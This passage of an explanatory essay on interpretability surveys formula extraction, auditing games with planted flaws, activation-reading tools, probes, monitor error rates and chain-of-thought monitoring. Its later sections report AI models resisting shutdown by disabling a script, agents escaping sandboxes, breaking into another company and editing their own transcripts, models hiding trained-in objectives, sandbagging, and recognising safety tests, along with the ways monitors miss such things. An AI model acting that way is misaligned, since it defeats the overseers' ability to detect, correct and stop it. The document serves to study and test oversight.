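Here r is the distance between the two objects, and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. If we ignore the tiny constant and the difference between 1.36 and 1.37, this equals

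(r − 1) × (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)/r.

This is the law for a spring with a natural length of 1. The force grows with the stretch, r − 1, and acts along the line between the objects. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 only set the direction in which the message measures the force.

Training the network first made the search much easier. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions and there are a billion candidate formulas for each. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ pairs. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, the program can search for each formula separately, which leaves two billion candidates in total.

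The method worked only if the researchers designed the network to be readable. In networks with 100 unrestricted numbers per message, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the most active numbers. When the researchers limited messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulation, the forces explained at least 94%. The penalty on large numbers worked about as well as this limit for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for electric charges.

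Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem for which nobody knew the formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from its own properties and those of its neighbours. From a simulation with 215,854 halos, they extracted this formula:

density excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ_j (C₄ + M_j) / (C₅ + (C₆d_j)^C₇)

M is the halo's mass, M_j and d_j are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. A similar formula that used speeds instead of masses had an error of 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed one.

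They also repeated the whole process without the densest 20% of halos, and the extraction produced a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on the halos used for training | Average error on the denser, hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the halos hidden during training, the network's error was 59% larger than the formula's. The formula probably generalises better because simple laws govern the simulation. Friedman and colleagues found the opposite with transformers, which became less reliable on new inputs when simplified. On the training halos, the formula's error was 28% larger than the network's. The network may have captured something about ordinary halos that the formula leaves out, although it could also have memorised chance patterns in its training data. Astronomers can use the formula without the network,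 but these tests used only simulated halos.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from examples

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

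AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a pattern in the activations that was stronger at every step of the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept and applied two filters:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
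- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

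| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. But if improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The researchers acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, but consider this less likely with players at this level.

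In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew each of these ideas, but the grandmaster found the combination "not natural". This player solved none of the first four puzzles, then two of four new ones after studying the concept.

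A grandmaster who has learned such an idea can use it without a computer. But the method produces example positions and no description, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own summaries may not capture the concepts fully. Anyone who wants more examples, or wants to check whether the idea applies in a new position, has to run AlphaZero. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason such ideas are hard to describe. They studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. This fits Olah's expectation that the concepts of very capable networks become alien, though it does not establish what the deeper layers represent instead.

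### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter network, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. A classifier built on Pleiades can use these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente trained the classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

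In 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described what the classifier relied on. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the last layer's activations into features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

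They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data. They used these 11 measures in a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They also built similar models from other measurements for comparison. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

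| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test included only 25 people, so the intervals overlap too much to establish that length is the best signal. The model based on all three measurements did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. Goodfire also accepts that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease, such as how the samples were collected.

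*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a separate study of 1,446 people, makes that less likely. It also detected Alzheimer's, using fragment sizes and other properties measured directly from DNA sequencing. The same result weakens the case that anyone needed Pleiades to find the signal, and cancer researchers were already using fragment patterns for early detection. Pleiades gave researchers a reason to look at fragment length first, among many possible signals. If larger trials confirm the result, a laboratory could run the test with 11 measurements and a weighted sum, without the network.

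### A piece of a network that sorts blood cells

Researchers can also cut out part of a network and run it alone. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this with scGPT, a network trained on the gene activity of individual cells. AI agents began by testing dozens of hypotheses about biological structure inside scGPT. The first hypothesis to pass all the preset tests was that scGPT represents how blood cells develop from stem cells.

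Kendiukhov copied weight matrices from scGPT's attention layers. His algorithm multiplies the activity of 1,200 genes in a cell by these weights, and a small trained layer reduces the result to ten numbers. Cells at similar stages of development should get similar numbers. Weights from one of scGPT's 96 attention heads worked about as well as the original combination of heads.

The algorithm put cells in developmental order better than the established methods did. Its order had an absolute correlation of 0.439 with the known order, compared with 0.331 for the next-best method. It was also slightly better at distinguishing two types of T cell (AUC 0.867, compared with 0.849). But the raw gene measurements were slightly better for identifying a cell's exact stage (56.7% accuracy, averaged over the stages, compared with 55.2%), and other established methods did better on some further measures.

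Biologists can run this algorithm without scGPT, but it is still mostly a table of 1.44 million numbers. A compressed version is easier to interpret. Four of its components account for about two-thirds of the performance lost when components are removed, and these four correspond to groups of genes for known families of blood cells. Some of the algorithm's knowledge also came from people, because Kendiukhov trained the small layer on a standard chart of how blood cells develop. The dilemma links understanding a network to no longer needing it, but most of this network became unnecessary for the task before anyone could fully understand the part that replaced it.

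### Results that people can check without understanding the network

People can also check what a network produces without examining its insides. *Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes this as a basis for AI safety. Powerful AI systems would come with formal proofs that they meet requirements written by people. An AI could do the hard work of finding a design and its proof, while a much simpler program checks the proof. People would then have to trust the checker and the requirements, but not the AI that wrote the proof. The paper also suggests using mechanistic interpretability to extract algorithms simple enough to verify, as MIPS later did for small tasks.

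In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to know how Claude found the argument to check the proof, which would remain valid if Anthropic deleted Claude.

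The proof establishes a theorem but gives no assurance about what Claude will do next. This approach also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a line, but nobody has a formal definition of "recommends no harmful treatment". Proofs about physical systems depend on assumptions about the world, as the proof for the simplified Pong did.

### Which knowledge came out whole

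The spring law could be extracted completely, because the formula describes everything the network had to learn about how two objects interact. The physicists had already described each object by named quantities, such as position and mass, and only the way to combine them was missing. Fragment length also had a name, so Goodfire could turn it into a short list of measurements, although nobody has established why those measurements are related to Alzheimer's. The chess ideas had no names and depended on the way many details of a position fit together. Grandmasters learned some of them from examples, but most of the information about when an idea works remained in AlphaZero.

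The proof of the Riemann hypothesis differs from all of these because it is complete and anyone can check it without Claude. The ability that produced it remains in the network, so mathematicians would have to run Claude again for help with another theorem.

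## Tests of oversight on models with planted flaws

Anyone who relies on a model itself, not just on a proof or formula that came out of it, has to ask what flaws it might have. According to the second half of Rudin's dilemma, an incomplete explanation gives no assurance about such flaws. Researchers can test that claim by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether other people or AI agents can find it.

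### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw and usually also to hide it. A second group, which does not know the flaw, investigates the model with a fixed set of tools and writes a report. The first group checks the report against the flaw it planted. Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by running the game with and without it. Black-box tools use only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools also use its weights or activations.

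Olah's team at OpenAI was already using such games in 2019, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher might alter an image network so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the misclassified pictures. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably.

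### An audit for a hidden objective

Several later studies build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden flaw concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the reward model is biased, the chatbot can learn to exploit the bias instead of giving better answers.

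*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its flaw. It first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, so noticing a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe was not enough.

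*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Their success is a counterexample to the claim that people can learn nothing reliable about a network they only partly understand. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and success depended on access to the training data. When AI agents later replaced the human teams, they could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for those documents. A real model's training data might contain no documents that reveal its flaws.

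### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted a method that worked without the training data. Their natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activations at one token, in one layer.
2. Give the activations to the first copy, the verbalizer, which receives them in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
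3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a new list of activations.
4. Compare the new list with the original. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjust the reconstructor to make the errors smaller still.

The researchers score the result as

fraction explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so, as with sparse autoencoders, some of the information is lost.

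A description can score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code that reconstructs the activations well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

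The method does not make the network unnecessary. It needs two more networks to describe the first, and people can read only the text that passes between those two.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new round of the hidden-objective game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the new tool. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

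That is a real improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Earlier work had also located features for reward-model bias in a particular layer, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would lack this advantage. Versions trained on a later layer often revealed individual biases but never their connection to reward models. When the agent could search the documents that had planted the flaw, it did well without the autoencoder, which added nothing.

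### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Nobody had planted flaws in this model, so the researchers had no list of known flaws to check their findings against and had to confirm each finding another way.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. In one conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples. This is strong evidence because anyone with access to the data can confirm the fault without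 trusting the autoencoder.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account. Words about deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

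The most important finding for oversight was that Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to recognise a safety test without writing that it had. The descriptions contained signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

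The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test. Checking more tokens would therefore have raised the percentages, which do not measure how strongly the model "believes" anything. The count moved in the expected direction when the researchers altered the model's activations to make it more or less inclined to treat a situation as a test. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the count fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although some of the differences were within the noise. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method missed cases where the model had openly acknowledged the test in writing, because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

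Statements in the descriptions are often false. One description of a poem about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. People can check statements about the text by reading it, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way, and those are the statements they most need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they test by other means.

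They also warn that the verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour) might carry the trigger in its activations in a form that the verbalizer's description leaves out.

### Asking questions about activations

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps rebuild the activations, so an auditor with a particular suspicion may prefer to ask a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. The auditor records activations from the model under study, adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, and types a question such as "What is the secret word?". The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions,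 yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

In one test, 20 models each gave clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, the model followed a coded instruction and kept it secret, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

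An oracle can score well without finding anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the text. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 imaginary people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle, and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles therefore recovered some facts that were only in the weights, but most of their answers were wrong.

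The oracles also answer when they have little information, and they cannot express doubt. A question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model has represented the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. A description that mentions Russian when the question didn't is better evidence.

### Audits in which ordinary questioning did better

Comparisons on one or two models can depend heavily on how those models acquired their flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a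 weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, working as an agent. It could always chat with the flawed model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Type | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Continue many pieces of raw text | black-box | 58.0% |
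| Write many messages as the user | black-box | 53.2% |
| Complete many replies from a forced opening | black-box | 51.6% |
| Push the activations towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model generated a wide range of prompts. Asking the audited model to write as the user can work because it learned to hide its behaviour only when writing as the assistant. For example, the model that flattered Anthropic staff wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker concealment training, and no white-box tool helped.

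White-box tools helped most with the easiest targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

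Some failures came from the auditing agent, not the tools. A sparse autoencoder found features for programming-contest input and output in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

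All 56 models had a planted flaw, so an auditor who said a model was flawed was always right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, and they classified only one correctly. Once they could train the models further, they classified two correctly. Probes of the activations gave useful evidence but also false alarms on harmless models. The study had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to establish how often auditors in general would miss sandbagging or raise a false alarm.

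### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Overseers who already know what kind of behaviour they are looking for may not need an explanation. They may be able to use a linear probe instead, which compares a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and then use the probe to classify new examples.

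In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such probes with classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features. Both had to detect requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised to get around a model's safeguards. To make the task harder, the researchers added harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. They expected the features to work better on unfamiliar disguises, because a classifier that used a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by accidental patterns.

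The linear probe generalized better than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features. On new kinds of requests and disguises, it had an AUC of about 0.999. No single feature could properly separate even the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it was clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

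The features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. Some of the harmless examples were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study of the same kind of classifier, found that simpler methods could detect such faults too. It also found that adding sparse autoencoders to simple methods did not consistently beat using the simple methods alone. The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after seeing its own results.

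This casts some doubt on the assumption that a more readable tool gives better oversight. People can rely on a probe to the extent that they have measured its errors, even if they can't interpret its weights. However, a probe finds only the kind of problem in its labelled examples. Nobody could have trained one to detect Russian replies to English questions before someone had noticed such replies, whereas people can train an autoencoder without deciding in advance what to look for.

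### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Partial understanding of a model can show that a flaw is present, but not that none exists. Once an auditor suspects a particular flaw, other people can test for it directly by prompting the model or searching its training data, so the tool that raised the suspicion does not need to be reliable. If the auditor finds nothing, they have no specific suspicion to test, and a flaw may still exist in a part of the model that the tool does not cover.

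A search that finds nothing is still worth something if people know how good the search is. Let π be the probability that a model has a certain flaw before the audit, and d the probability that the audit finds the flaw if it is there. If auditors never report the flaw in a model that lacks it, then

P(flaw, given that the audit found nothing) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

Suppose π is 10%. The probability after a clean audit depends on d:

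| Chance that the audit finds the flaw (d) | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The lower success rate for natural language autoencoders in the hidden-objective game was 12%. At that rate, a clean audit would be very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Ten clean audits would reduce the probability of a hidden objective to 3%, but only if each had an independent chance of finding it. Attempts with the same tool often miss the same things. An agent that used the autoencoder from the wrong layer could search many times without seeing a reference to reward models.

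This calculation needs the detection rate for a flaw that nobody has found, whereas the bound for the bank's surrogate comes from counting disagreements. Rudin's argument is close to right about the absence of flaws, because an incomplete explanation gives assurance only in proportion to a detection rate, and auditors can measure that rate only on flaws they already know about.

### A monitor whose alarms are mostly false

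Even a tool with known error rates can mislead people when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, and one in 10,000 is bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones.

| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. As with the descriptions of neurons that rarely fire, false positives far outnumber the real cases. An AUC can hide this problem because it does not depend on how rare the bad cases are.

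A company that blocked every action the monitor flagged would stop about 111 good actions for each bad one. That might be acceptable for actions that can wait, but not for most work. The monitor is much more useful for choosing which actions people should review, since they would see 90% of the bad actions by reading 1% of all actions. At five minutes per action, they would need about nine hours, on average, to find each bad one, compared with more than 800 hours if they picked actions at random.

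If a slower, more careful second check also caught 90% of bad actions and raised false alarms on 1% of good ones, it would reduce the 10,089 alarms to about 181, of which 81 would be real. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. If both react to the same harmless words, the second would remove few false alarms.

The monitor is also useful when the aim is to detect a bad tendency in the model rather than stop every bad action. One confirmed case may be enough to justify an investigation. But finding no confirmed cases is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught the kind of bad action this model takes. The 10% of bad actions it misses might all be of one kind, and if a model took only that kind, the monitor would never catch its bad actions.

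### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Auditing games measure success on flaws that researchers trained into a model, usually with a small amount of data about one topic. This training tends to leave traces throughout the model's activations. In the game with the secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of the model's reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Flaws that arise in normal training may not stand out this way.

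In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on unplanned behaviour. An AI agent searched many responses for something odd, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. It said that a function with the inputs 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code called the inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

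The researchers then showed another agent the original conversation and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped in auditing games. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model. This held for auditors from three companies, and after an overnight attempt to find better ways to use the tools.

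The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included that causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculator. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the researchers had helped to develop those autoencoders.

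The test was limited because the agents could read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come too close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Editing the prompt could also reveal the cause of every behaviour in the test, so explaining the behaviour didn't require a white-box tool. White-box tools might be more useful when no such experiment is possible, but in those cases it is also hardest to tell whether their results are correct.

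Planted flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all tools, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how interpretable a flawed model is depends strongly on how it was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a flawed model's realism correlate with how well auditors do on it. It recommends, among other things, moving the flawed model's weights part of the way back towards those of the original model. But it warns that researchers could optimise these measures without making the models more realistic.

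Some planted flaws could be harder to find than natural ones. The models in the sandbagging game had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that learned to underperform on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to avoid detection. The detection rate for a planted flaw could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for a natural one, and an auditor who uses it in the formula for d cannot tell which.

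## Interpretability in the oversight of deployed models

Companies sell models they only partly understand, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed their priorities in response.

### Two changes of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a near-complete account of a network still looks far out of reach, and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It learned little from measuring how well they reconstructed activations, and far more from trying them on concrete tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reports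 that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

For each project, the team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable test that tracks a real safety problem, and tries the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with shutting down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

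Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break networks into readable components and describe how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and was having more success translating activations into text. The company also had a more urgent need for the team to explain misbehaviour that had already occurred, catch new misbehaviour during training and use, and anticipate how training would affect later models.

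### The case for keeping the ambitious goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argued that a deceptive model's behaviour is a poor guide to its aims, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He also hoped that looking inside models would let developers systematically block attempts to get around safeguards, instead of discovering them one at a time. He bet that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

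Lindsey writes, weeks before 2027, that the team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has therefore not reached its goal, which required a high detection rate but not a full explanation. Amodei's longer-term bet still has years left.

The strongest objections to DeepMind's change concern how science advances. In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that people usually can't say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have steered them to other work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should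 continue with it, but argues that too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because interpretability methods take more resources than ordinary questioning, judging both by the same short-term results would leave only the interpretability projects that outperform questioning, whether or not they produce any understanding. Some researchers are still pursuing fuller explanations by redesigning the network, as Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did with their weight-sparse transformers.

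Which side is right depends partly on what auditors are trying to do. Simple methods are often enough to find a particular fault. To rule out unknown faults, however, auditors would need to know how often their methods detect faults, and they cannot learn that from a list of solved proxy tasks. A deeper theory might provide this detection rate, but nobody has yet obtained one for a large model.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

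Many current models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning before an answer or action. Developers use other models to scan it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful chain-of-thought monitors can be. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitor at the time. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in James Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the monitor would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the break-in.

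But written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models compute more steps within their layers, they leave less text for a monitor to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, warns more generally in *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

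Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while computing something else. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of training runs accidentally used the chain of thought. The company traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

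Models may also tamper with the record directly. The agents in the OpenAI incident looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. The outside investigators found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and could not rule out more skillful ones they had missed.

These developments explain the growing demand for white-box monitors. Activations record computation that does not appear in the model's output, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether people can interpret them accurately.

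### Audits before release

The best-known success is a correction to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement over earlier models. But it was also much better at recognising when it was being tested, which could explain the score.

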